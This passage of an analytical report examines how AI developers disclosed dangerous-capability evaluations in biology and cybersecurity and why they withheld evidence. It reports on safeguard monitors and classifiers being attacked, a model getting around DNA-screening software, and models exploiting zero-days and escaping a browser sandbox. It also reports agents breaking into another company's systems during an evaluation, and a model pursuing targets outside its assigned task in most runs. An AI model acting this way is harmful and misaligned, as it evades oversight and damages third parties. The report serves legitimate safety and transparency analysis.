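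Expert judgement could also have tipped the decision. The framework lets the Safety Advisory Group use "holistic judgment" as well as scores, and SecureBio and the seven experts were more worried than the automated tests alone would justify. The card doesn't specify how much weight the group gave their views. It is also hard to tell whether experts would have said the same about o3, because its card reports no comparable biology sessions.

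OpenAI's stated reason for the High rating is accumulated doubt. The argument makes sense, since a series of small steps will eventually cross any threshold, and a company that looks at each step alone may never notice. But it doesn't explain why the threshold fell between o3 and ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp since its deep research card, which came out before o3's. An outsider can't tell how many more small steps OpenAI would have allowed.

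The last possibility is that the safeguards were ready. A High rating in April would have required OpenAI to have strong enough protections before releasing o3. By June it had added early versions of them to o3 and other models, so the rating would have delayed a release less. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two layers of monitoring. A classifier picks out anything about biology, and a reasoning model then determines whether the user may see it. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many requests, and OpenAI says it patched all of them.

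OpenAI did not say in the ChatGPT agent card that the readiness of these protections influenced the rating, but the timing is consistent with that, and the company gave a similar reason for GPT-5 the following month. Accumulated doubt is the best-documented explanation for the rating, while the automated scores explain very little of it. SecureBio's findings about research ability are the best evidence that something had actually changed.

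The April rating might also have been the mistake. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored 42.0%, while human experts scored 22.6% on questions chosen to suit their specialities, according to results OpenAI published in August. That makes it hard to see why OpenAI rated o3 below the threshold, though it doesn't prove that the model could guide a novice through making a weapon.

### Public and private evidence

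The disclosures on ChatGPT agent sort into the same five layers as those on Opus 4.

| Layer | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | Treated as High in biology and chemistry, without definitive evidence | The Safety Advisory Group's deliberations |
| Summary scores | Charts for the automated tests, the experts' average rating, and the novice trial's averages, margins and p-values | Each expert's ratings and the exact scores on two sets of SecureBio questions |
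| Methods | Numbers of questions and testers, time limits, and who wrote and graded most tests | The scores that would have pointed to High, and the detailed threat model |
| Test items and transcripts | The published protocol questions that OpenAI adapted | The weapons questions, the novices' quizzes and answers, and the experts' conversations with the model |
| Access to the model | The released product, with safeguards | The unrestricted version, which SecureBio and the seven experts used |

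OpenAI calls the safeguards part of the card a public summary of an internal report. The internal report also contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI gave the UK institute non-public information, such as its monitors' reasoning and the text of its policies. The UK institute and its American counterpart used their access to attack the safeguards. The card describes no government test of how dangerous the model would be without those safeguards.

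The largest gap in OpenAI's card is that it omits the "indicative thresholds", the scores that would have suggested a High capability. The card compares the automated scores with those of experts, and readers can see that ChatGPT agent resembled o3, but they can't tell how close either model came to the thresholds. Anthropic, by contrast, published the cut-offs for its planning trial.

### How the claim changed in the retelling

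OpenAI said near the top of the system card, and again on the short web page that introduces it, that the rating was precautionary and that it lacked definitive evidence. This caveat was less prominent in the press coverage. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, reported the rating for Fortune the next day, under a headline that ends "dangerous bioweapon development". The summary below the headline is more careful and says the model could potentially help novices, but the article then says the rating "means the model can provide meaningful assistance to 'novice' actors". It reports OpenAI's caveat further down.

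Nolan's article therefore includes the correct claim, that OpenAI was treating the model as High without being sure that it met the definition. But the article opens by presenting the framework's definition of High as a finding about ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI made this mistake easy by using one label both for models that meet the threshold and for models it treats as if they did. Its staff also blurred the distinction. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that "the risk is very real" and, in the same post, that nobody could say for sure whether the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm. OpenAI safety researcher Keren Gu wrote in a thread reproduced in the LessWrong post *GPT Agent Is Standing By* that High covers a model that could significantly lower barriers to misuse "even if risk isn't certain". The framework's definition does not contain that qualification.

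Other outlets changed the claim differently. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes the phrase about helping a novice to create severe harm and puts "could potentially" in front of it. The phrase comes from the sentence in which OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* changes the caveat to say there is no direct evidence the model "has enabled" such harm, which is about past misuse, whereas OpenAI was talking about what the model could do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, came much closer in *Risky Business*, which says OpenAI believed there was a risk that the agent could meaningfully help novices.

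### GPT-5 and later models

Three weeks after the ChatGPT agent launch, OpenAI used almost the same wording in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), writing that it lacked definitive evidence about the model's reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, and was taking a precautionary approach.

OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same High label but explained it differently. It wrote that GPT-5 "remains on the cusp" of the High threshold and that it was applying the rating mainly to prepare the organisation for future updates. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had suggested that small gains might already have carried the model across the threshold. A model that remains on the cusp has presumably not crossed it, so the GPT-5 statement is closer to "not yet" than to "we can't tell".

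The outside results are consistent with that reading. SecureBio found gpt-5-thinking broadly similar to o3. It scored 41.4% on the virology test, compared with 42.0% for o3, and 53.7% on questions about human pathogens, compared with 58.3%. It did slightly better on the hardest biology questions, scoring 47.6% to o3's 44.1%.

OpenAI made one useful change to its methods by adding a test built from 52 laboratory protocols that scientists had used themselves and that were not available online. This time it named an indicative threshold of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts. It reported that gpt-5-thinking scored highest, one point above o3. It also replaced its earlier virology test with a harder version, in which a question can have several correct answers. The expert baseline changed from an average of 40% to a median of 22.1%, so readers comparing the two system cards could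 easily misjudge the trend.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has since replaced that wording with a firm finding that a model meets the biology threshold. By March 2026, OpenAI had shifted some of its attention to cybersecurity, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) presented High-level cyber safeguards as the main change from earlier models in the series. The system card for *GPT-5.5* still included the 2025 virology and protocol tests among its biology tests.

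Evidence from outside testers has since become stronger. SecureBio reported that a later pre-release model scored 52.0% on the virology test, higher than any model it had tested before and above every human expert in its comparison group. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version without safeguards set a new record on a task that tests designing genetic sequences to get past DNA suppliers' screening. On most attempts it found a known way around one commercial screening program, though SecureBio considers the method inconvenient in practice. The version OpenAI planned to release refused the task.

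## How did the cyber announcements of 2026 differ from the biology ones?

The main announcements of 2026 were about hacking, and the companies claimed more in them than they had about biology. In February OpenAI used the same cautious wording it had used for ChatGPT agent, but by September it said outright that a model had reached the highest threshold in its framework. In April Anthropic withheld a model from the public because of the model's hacking ability, but did not declare that it had reached any threshold.

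A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about and so haven't fixed. Engineers harden software by adding defences that make flaws difficult to use. One common defence is a sandbox, which confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over can't reach the rest of the computer.

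### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. According to The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI models, OpenAI's framework counts a model as High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale. A model could do that by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

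As in biology, OpenAI had forecast the rating. It wrote in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card that it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". It still placed GPT-5.2-Codex below that threshold.

The announcement was precautionary. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but could not "rule out the possibility". It had used only the first phrase for ChatGPT agent. The second phrase makes the claim clearer because readers learn from it that OpenAI had tried and failed to show that the model was below the threshold.

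Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful. Fortune (2026) quoted his post on X calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", a few lines after reporting the company's caveat. His post presented a precaution as a finding, whereas with ChatGPT agent journalists had been responsible for much of that shift.

The rating led to extra safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. According to *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI page for software developers, classifiers would also watch for suspicious activity and send risky traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. Legitimate security researchers could apply for fuller access.

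For its High ratings, OpenAI relied on an internal set of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string, and on a benchmark called CVE-Bench. Seven months later it had retired both because its models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further gains, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### What Anthropic claimed for Claude Mythos Preview

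Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), members of Anthropic's red team, reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. They had identified thousands of flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. They also said that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

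The researchers put a piece of software and its source code in a container with no internet connection, gave Mythos Preview a paragraph-long prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability, and let it work. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, they ran many copies of the model and pointed each at a different file. Another copy then read each report and filtered out mistakes and minor problems.

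Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining reports held up equally well, they would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. This extrapolation is shaky because the 198 are probably not a random sample. Anthropic sends its contractors the reports that look most severe after the model has filtered them.

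In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had not published how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. A model that raises thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through them. The objection is weaker for bugs in which a program misuses its memory, because standard tools detect these errors automatically and very reliably. Most of the bugs that Carlini and colleagues described were of this kind, and they had found no false alarms among the memory errors reported in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. They admitted that they had no comparable check for logic bugs, where a program does something its designers never intended but doesn't crash. An overall false-alarm rate would have shown how much logic bugs reduced the reliability of the model's reports as a whole.

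Anthropic also published benchmark results in the model's system card, and Carlini and colleagues added others.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, one attempt each | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Firefox 147: turn known flaws into working exploits | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| About 7,000 entry points in open-source projects: crashes in the two mildest of five categories | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
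| The same entry points: full control of the program | None | 10 |

Mythos Preview also solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public benchmark, in each of ten attempts. Anthropic said this meant Cybench was no longer informative.

The 181 Firefox exploits became the most famous number in the announcement. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser and ran five trials on each, for 250 in all. If the 181 exploits came from those trials, as seems likely, the success rate was about 72%.

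Schneier and Lie described the result as 181 "usable attacks", which overstates it. 181 is the number of successful trials, not of separate ways into Firefox, and nearly all of them relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. The test also used only Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages, and left out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences. The improvement was still large. Mythos Preview did better than its predecessors even after Anthropic removed those two bugs. Across both versions of the test, it used four different bugs to run code of its choosing, while Opus 4.6 managed one, unreliably.

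Carlini and colleagues also reported failures. After several thousand scans, Mythos Preview had found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them. It did exploit the kernel in nearly a dozen cases where the attacker could already run programs on the machine, by chaining two to four flaws. Early outside testers found that the model could attack weakly defended company networks but did not find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox.

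### Which bugs Anthropic described

Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities when the announcement came out. Anthropic said describing the rest would be irresponsible, so readers could examine only a few.

Carlini and colleagues explained three of the new flaws in detail.

- A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely.
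- A flaw in FFmpeg had gone unnoticed for 16 years. They thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.
- A flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, had gone unnoticed for 17 years. It let an attacker on the internet take complete control of certain servers, and Mythos Preview wrote the exploit without help.

Only the FreeBSD case supports the claim that the model can build serious exploits as well as find bugs. It is strong evidence of autonomy, because an independent security firm had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. It is weaker evidence that the model can exploit hardened software, because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, the defences that normally block this sort of attack did not apply to that part of FreeBSD.

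Carlini and colleagues could not show the exploits that Mythos Preview had written for new flaws, so they offered evidence from old ones. They gave the model a list of 100 vulnerabilities already reported in Linux. It chose 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. They published two of these exploits in full. Both work only with a permission that most hardened machines disable, and the flaws could have been in the model's training data. Carlini and colleagues thought the training data was unlikely to explain the results because the model's unpublished exploits for new flaws were equally sophisticated.

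The 7 April announcement kept the evidence for its broadest claims private. It gave no technical details of any browser exploit, because none of the flaws had patches, and it withheld most of the exploits for other operating systems. It also didn't name a virtual machine product, the kind of software that keeps cloud customers' data separate, in which the model had found a flaw but couldn't fully exploit it. According to the announcement, the examples it could discuss were the simplest ones and understated the model's abilities. That may be right, but readers couldn't check it at the time.

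Anthropic limited the secrecy by publishing digital fingerprints of some of the private reports and promising to release the reports themselves once the disclosure process had finished, at most 135 days after reporting each flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August 2026.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work and did not release it to the public. It described the programme in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

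Anthropic restricted the release to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before other developers released models with similar abilities, which it expected to happen soon. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in May that the model's skill at building exploits had been a primary motive for the restriction. Their main worry was that it could assemble separate steps into complete attacks.

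Anthropic never declared that Mythos Preview had crossed a danger threshold for cybersecurity, though many people took the decision to withhold the model as a sign that it had. In the system card, Anthropic measured the model against thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model and automated research, but it covered hacking in a separate section and set no threshold for it. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and it concluded in the same card that catastrophic risks "remain low".

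Anthropic could describe the danger more firmly in cyber than in biology, but its policy for deciding on restrictions had no rule for cyber, so it imposed its most visible restriction outside that policy. The policy did cover biology, where Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" whether Mythos Preview met the CB-1 threshold and used classifiers as it had for earlier models.

This decision covered one model, and Anthropic expected to release others of similar strength once it had better safeguards. In June it released a new model in two forms. It offered Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with blocks on hacking and other high-risk tasks, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which lacked those blocks, to a small number of trusted partners, starting with Glasswing members. On 6 October it opened a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals, including access to its most capable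 models, and moved the Glasswing members into one of those levels.

OpenAI also restricted a model in April. According to Schneier and Lie, it announced that GPT-5.4-Cyber was too dangerous for the general public.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI made a more formal announcement on 7 August, saying that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In July its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation, and OpenAI had paused some of its training to improve security. OpenAI said that Astra had not taken part in that attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI would expand its testing, slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

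OpenAI said 25 days later, on 1 September, that it had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Four days earlier, it had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, after holding the run back until new security requirements were in place.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them, "of all severity levels", without human help. The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. Both conditions describe what the model can do by itself, whereas the biology thresholds mention a novice or a team that the model helps.

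OpenAI didn't specify which condition Astra met, but its plain-language summary follows the exploit condition. OpenAI said that "with the right tools and access" Astra can discover unknown flaws and work out how to use them against many well-protected systems, "without a person guiding each step". The summary is somewhat looser than the condition because it replaces "hardened" and "critical" with "well-protected", omits the words about severity, and allows for a person to guide some of the steps.

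Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* also stretched the claim by calling Astra the first model to pose such a risk. OpenAI had said only that Astra was the first model it had placed at that level, and it had no reason to rate Anthropic's models on its scale.

Astra went on sale within days. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed". Ordinary users got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and a small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached its highest threshold and released it widely, whereas in April Anthropic had withheld a model without declaring a threshold. Outsiders can therefore learn little from a threshold announcement about who will be able to use the model.

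### Does the evidence meet the conditions?

OpenAI compared Astra mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model.

| Evidence | Result for Astra | Condition it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser | 100% | Neither directly, though exploit-building is part of both |
| OpenAI's own set of 20 recent V8 flaws | Far more successes than Sol, and two zero-days | Exploit condition |
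| Sandbox Bench: 22 challenges based on software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 solved, against 1 for Sol | Exploit condition |
| SRE-Bench: work out how 262 compiled programs function without their source code | 99.2% with four attempts, against 68.7% for Sol | Exploit condition, indirectly |
| Browser test supervised by OpenAI's experts | Working attack on the official release after 41 hours | Exploit condition |
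| Operating system test supervised by OpenAI's experts | Full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours | Exploit condition |
| Simulated attacks by the security firm Irregular | 9 of 10 scenarios solved at least once, and 59% of attempts on average | Attack condition |

ExploitBench produced the most quotable score but is the least informative test in the table. The model receives the vulnerable code, a short description and the fix for each flaw, so it doesn't need to discover anything. It gets five attempts and full marks if any of them works. The test also covers only the browser's engine.

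OpenAI thought the perfect score might be inflated by what the model remembered from training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw from the following year and succeeded with that. The score therefore no longer measures the skill the test was built for, though an attacker might not care which flaw works.

To get around this problem, OpenAI built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol and used far fewer tokens (the units of text a model produces). It also found and used two zero-days that OpenAI had not put in the test. These results are better evidence because Astra cannot have memorised flaws that were unpublished when its training data ended. But the test covers only one component, so it is weak evidence of how Astra would do on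 other kinds of software.

Sandbox Bench is broader. All but one of its 22 challenges involved flaws still unknown to the software's maintainers. Astra solved four of the five challenges in programs that run code, five of the 14 in programs that read files and one of the three in programs that control network traffic. OpenAI cautioned that its own security doesn't depend on this software, which it surrounds with stronger layers. Astra's ten successes show that it can exploit a range of real software, but an attacker would find most of that software only at the outer edge of a hardened system.

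The expert-led tests come closest to the exploit condition. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, along with standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. Its experts could supervise for safety and check the results but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke into the browser and out of its sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the version they had supplied lacked some of the released product's defences. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours.

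That correction slightly weakens the claim of no human intervention, because people noticed that the first target was too easy. They gave no technical help, though.

OpenAI gave two different accounts of the operating system test. It said in its 1 September post that Astra had combined several flaws into one attack. It said in the system card two days later that Astra had found several flaws and used one of them to complete the attack. The two accounts may describe different runs. The discrepancy hardly affects whether Astra met the threshold, but nobody outside OpenAI can resolve it while the company withholds the system's name and the details.

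The word "many" is the hardest to interpret, and OpenAI gives no number for it. If it refers to machines, a single flaw in a popular browser could be enough, because every installed copy of that version has the flaw. The more natural reading is many different systems, and the published evidence for that includes one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. OpenAI could argue that these are among the hardest targets, so a model that can break both could break plenty of easier ones. Astra's near-perfect score on SRE-Bench supports this argument, because companies distribute much critical software without its source code.

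Irregular's testers, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. They did see Astra find serious zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. It solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular and OpenAI may have defined "hardened" differently, or OpenAI may have given the model more time. OpenAI published both findings without reconciling them.

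To support the word "many", OpenAI would need to list, before testing, the kinds of system it considers critical, such as browsers, phones, cloud platforms and industrial equipment. It would then need to report how many official, fully defended releases Astra attacked and how many it broke. It would also have to clarify "all severity levels", because the operating system attack worked only from an existing account on the machine, which usually makes a flaw less severe than one a stranger can use over the internet.

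The attack condition has less support. OpenAI's own tests cover finding and exploiting flaws, but a whole operation would also involve choosing a strategy, moving between machines and staying hidden. Irregular's scenarios come closest to testing one, but OpenAI does not describe how well defended the simulated networks were. Astra did worst on Irregular's tasks for evading detection, with an average success rate of 52%.

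Based on the published evidence, Astra can probably do what the exploit condition describes in some hardened systems, but it is less certain that it can do so in many. That evidence is still far more than OpenAI ever showed for biology.

### Why the companies were firmer about hacking

In the Astra system card, OpenAI stated that the model met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In biology and chemistry, it still treated the model as High only as a precaution, more than a year after first taking that precaution with ChatGPT agent.

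| High biology test | Score that would suggest High | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI now publishes the scores that would suggest a High capability, which it did not do for ChatGPT agent. Astra exceeded three of the four scores, though it exceeded one of them only if every refusal is counted as a correct answer. OpenAI thought two of the tests might be saturated, and said that laboratory studies with real people "may ultimately change this conclusion".

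The announcements differed mainly because a hacking test can include the dangerous act itself, whereas biology testers have to rely on quizzes, written plans and expert opinion. In a hacking test, testers install a copy of the browser on an isolated machine, let the model attack it, and know within seconds whether the exploit has worked. Nobody gets hurt if it does, provided that the isolation holds, but the Hugging Face incident showed that it may not.

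Unlike an uplift trial, a hacking test also needs no comparison group, because Astra either takes control of the browser or it doesn't. A human baseline would still help show how much the model adds. Carlini and colleagues offer only an informal one, reporting that professional testers said some exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

A model that can hack may need only a network connection to cause harm, whereas one that knows how to make a pathogen needs a person with a laboratory. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra therefore cover both malicious users and the model acting without permission. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

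Defenders also want these skills, so the companies control who gets them. Both companies can block most questions about making pathogens while hindering biologists only modestly, but blocking everything that looks like a cyberattack would stop people who search for flaws in order to fix them. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told Axios that the capabilities would help defenders but could also make attackers more effective without the right safeguards. Glasswing and OpenAI's testing programme for Astra both try to separate defenders from attackers by vetting users.

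### What a patch proves

The companies' reason for secrecy in the cyber cases was also temporary. Describing an unpatched flaw is dangerous, but publishing the details does much less harm once the maintainers have fixed it and users have installed the fix. Biology has no equivalent of a patch, so a good plan for making a weapon stays dangerous, and Anthropic may never be able to publish the plans its volunteers wrote.

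Software fixes usually leave public evidence. When open-source software is fixed, anyone can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, or install the old version and test the flaw. The FreeBSD flaw has an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and three of the FFmpeg flaws that Mythos Preview found had fixes in version 8.1 by the time Anthropic announced the model. If the thousands of other reports are genuine, many more such fixes should follow, and if they don't, outsiders will have good reason to doubt the total. Fixes to closed software are harder to examine because its owner may reveal very little about what changed.

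A patch proves that the flaw existed, but not that the model found it without help, and it doesn't show how many attempts failed. In the OpenBSD search, readers know the number and cost of the runs only because Anthropic disclosed them. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand that together cost nearly $20,000, and Anthropic could not have known in advance which would succeed.

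A patch also doesn't show how hard the flaw was to find. An old bug may have survived because it was subtle or because few people had looked there. Schneier and Lie note that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

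OpenAI has so far promised outsiders less future evidence than Anthropic did. It said that it had reported the flaws Astra found to the maintainers and was withholding the products' names because some systems might remain unpatched, but it set no date for publishing the names. If it names the browser and the operating system, security researchers will be able to confirm that Astra found real flaws in two hardened systems, although they would need a longer list to confirm that it found them in "many".

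## Why do developers keep the results back, and which reasons hold up?

OpenAI has a good reason not to name the browser and the operating system that Astra broke into, because their users may still be at risk. Developers also withhold evidence to avoid teaching attackers, to keep their tests usable, to protect their safeguards, to follow the rules of partners and governments, and to stay ahead of competitors. Critics suspect that they sometimes do it because the evidence is weak. Each reason justifies withholding some kinds of evidence better than others, and one that justifies withholding a transcript may not justify withholding a sample size.

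### Instructions for attackers

Withholding results to avoid spreading dangerous information is easiest to justify in biology. If a volunteer in an uplift trial writes a good plan for producing a dangerous agent, publishing the plan makes it available to everyone. The grading rubric is nearly as sensitive, because it lists the steps a plan must get right and the mistakes that would ruin it. Chat transcripts contain the model's help in its most usable form. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), a study of whether such models could help people obtain pandemic agents, prints only selected responses and omits the detailed chat logs. Readers with a legitimate interest can ask for more, and the researchers consider each request separately.

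Publishing some of the methods is also dangerous. A detailed threat model describes where novices usually fail and how an AI model could get them past that point. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends sharing full threat models only with trusted experts. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

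The risk of helping an attacker doesn't justify withholding the number of volunteers, the time they had, the graders' qualifications, the average scores or the score at which the company would have acted. An attacker who learns that twelve people averaged 60% is no closer to a weapon. Scores for each stage of the work are more sensitive, since they could show an attacker where the model is most useful, but a developer can number the stages instead of naming them. OpenAI went further with ChatGPT agent, naming anthrax and abrin and publishing the novices' average scores for each.

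### Test questions that leak

AI models learn partly from text on the web, so a published test question may end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) raises the worse possibility that other people could use the questions to train their own models to be better at the dangerous task.

Leaks also spoil trials with people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared biology novices with and without AI models on eight sets of questions and tasks. A few participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those benchmarks early.

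The risk of contamination justifies keeping most questions and answers private while a test is in use, but not hiding the number of questions, the answer format or the scoring method. Developers can also publish one example, which carries much less risk of contamination than publishing a whole benchmark. This justification ends when a company retires a test, as OpenAI did with its older hacking puzzles, although biology questions may remain dangerous for longer.

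Companies could also report how much of a test appeared in their models' training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on their openness and found that none adequately disclosed this overlap.

### Safeguards and unpatched flaws

Someone who knows what a classifier looks for can word a request to get past it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue for giving outside testers more access, but accept that testers who can examine a developer's classifiers will learn the classifiers' weaknesses, and that a leak of what they learn would help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold working bypasses, the instructions given to monitoring models and the settings at which a classifier blocks a request.

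The fear of helping attackers bypass safeguards is a poor reason to withhold capability results, because developers run most capability tests on versions without safeguards. The scores from Anthropic's planning trial, for example, don't help anyone bypass the safeguards on the public version of Claude. The case for withholding the safeguards' error rates is stronger, since attackers who know that a safeguard often fails have more reason to keep trying. But OpenAI published the share of dangerous material its monitor caught, and Anthropic published how many people beat an earlier version of its classifiers, so both companies evidently considered such figures safe to share.

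For software flaws, a developer needs to withhold only the product's name and the details of the flaw, and only until users have installed a fix. Publishing the number of attempts, the share of false reports and the hours that experts spent helping doesn't endanger users, so a developer can release these figures on the first day.

Anthropic sets a deadline for its flaw reports, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar limit for weaknesses in AI models themselves. Developers could share these weaknesses more widely after fixing them or after a set period, such as 12 months. Where there is no deadline, as with the products that Astra attacked, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is delaying publication or refusing it.

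### Partners, governments and competitors

Sometimes the developer does not control the evidence, as with the US government's nuclear tests of Claude Opus 4. Secrecy law or export controls could force a developer to withhold everything except the claim itself. The developer can still name the tester, describe the subject in general terms and identify the rule that prevents publication. The tester can also confirm publicly that the developer's summary of the findings is fair.

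This reason is much weaker when the partner is a contractor, because a company that hires experts to judge its model can agree with them beforehand on a version of their report that it may publish.

Commercial secrecy is most persuasive as a reason to withhold details of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best in a test. The prompts, tools and extra training that bring out a dangerous skill may also improve a product. Experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum disagreed, and many wanted elicitation methods made public. The Forum recommended sharing them only among trusted experts, but suggested that developers could tell the public how many hours they spent and what general kinds of tools they used.

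Scores are harder to defend as trade secrets. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that sharing results before a release could alert competitors to a coming product and lead them to rush out their own with less safety testing. That worry mostly ends on release day, when the system card usually appears and competitors can try the model.

Wan and colleagues also found that Anthropic disclosed almost everything OpenAI did and more. Because the two companies compete directly, this suggests that competition leaves companies considerable freedom to publish more. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the index, where the average was 40, but its score is weaker evidence because the index covers many subjects besides dangerous capabilities and IBM sells mainly to businesses.

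### Weak evidence

Companies don't cite weak evidence as a reason for secrecy, but one could reasonably argue that it is. A small trial can produce a misleading number, which journalists may repeat without the caveats, so the developer may want to check it first. That justifies a short delay and a clear warning next to the number, but not withholding the sample size or margin of error, which readers need to recognise a weak result. A developer making a precautionary declaration also has little to lose by admitting that its evidence is thin.

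Missing explanations can hide weaknesses even when the numbers are public. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 system card. On a virology test, o3 and the older model o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no improvement. OpenAI had used a format in which the model chooses one answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI disclosed the format it used but not that an easier format might hide an improvement. A sentence explaining this would have warned readers without helping an attacker.

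### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests. They work at organisations including METR, SecureBio and GovAI, a research institute, and they consulted 23 outside experts, some of them from AI companies. The first version covers automated benchmarks and has 28 criteria in six groups:

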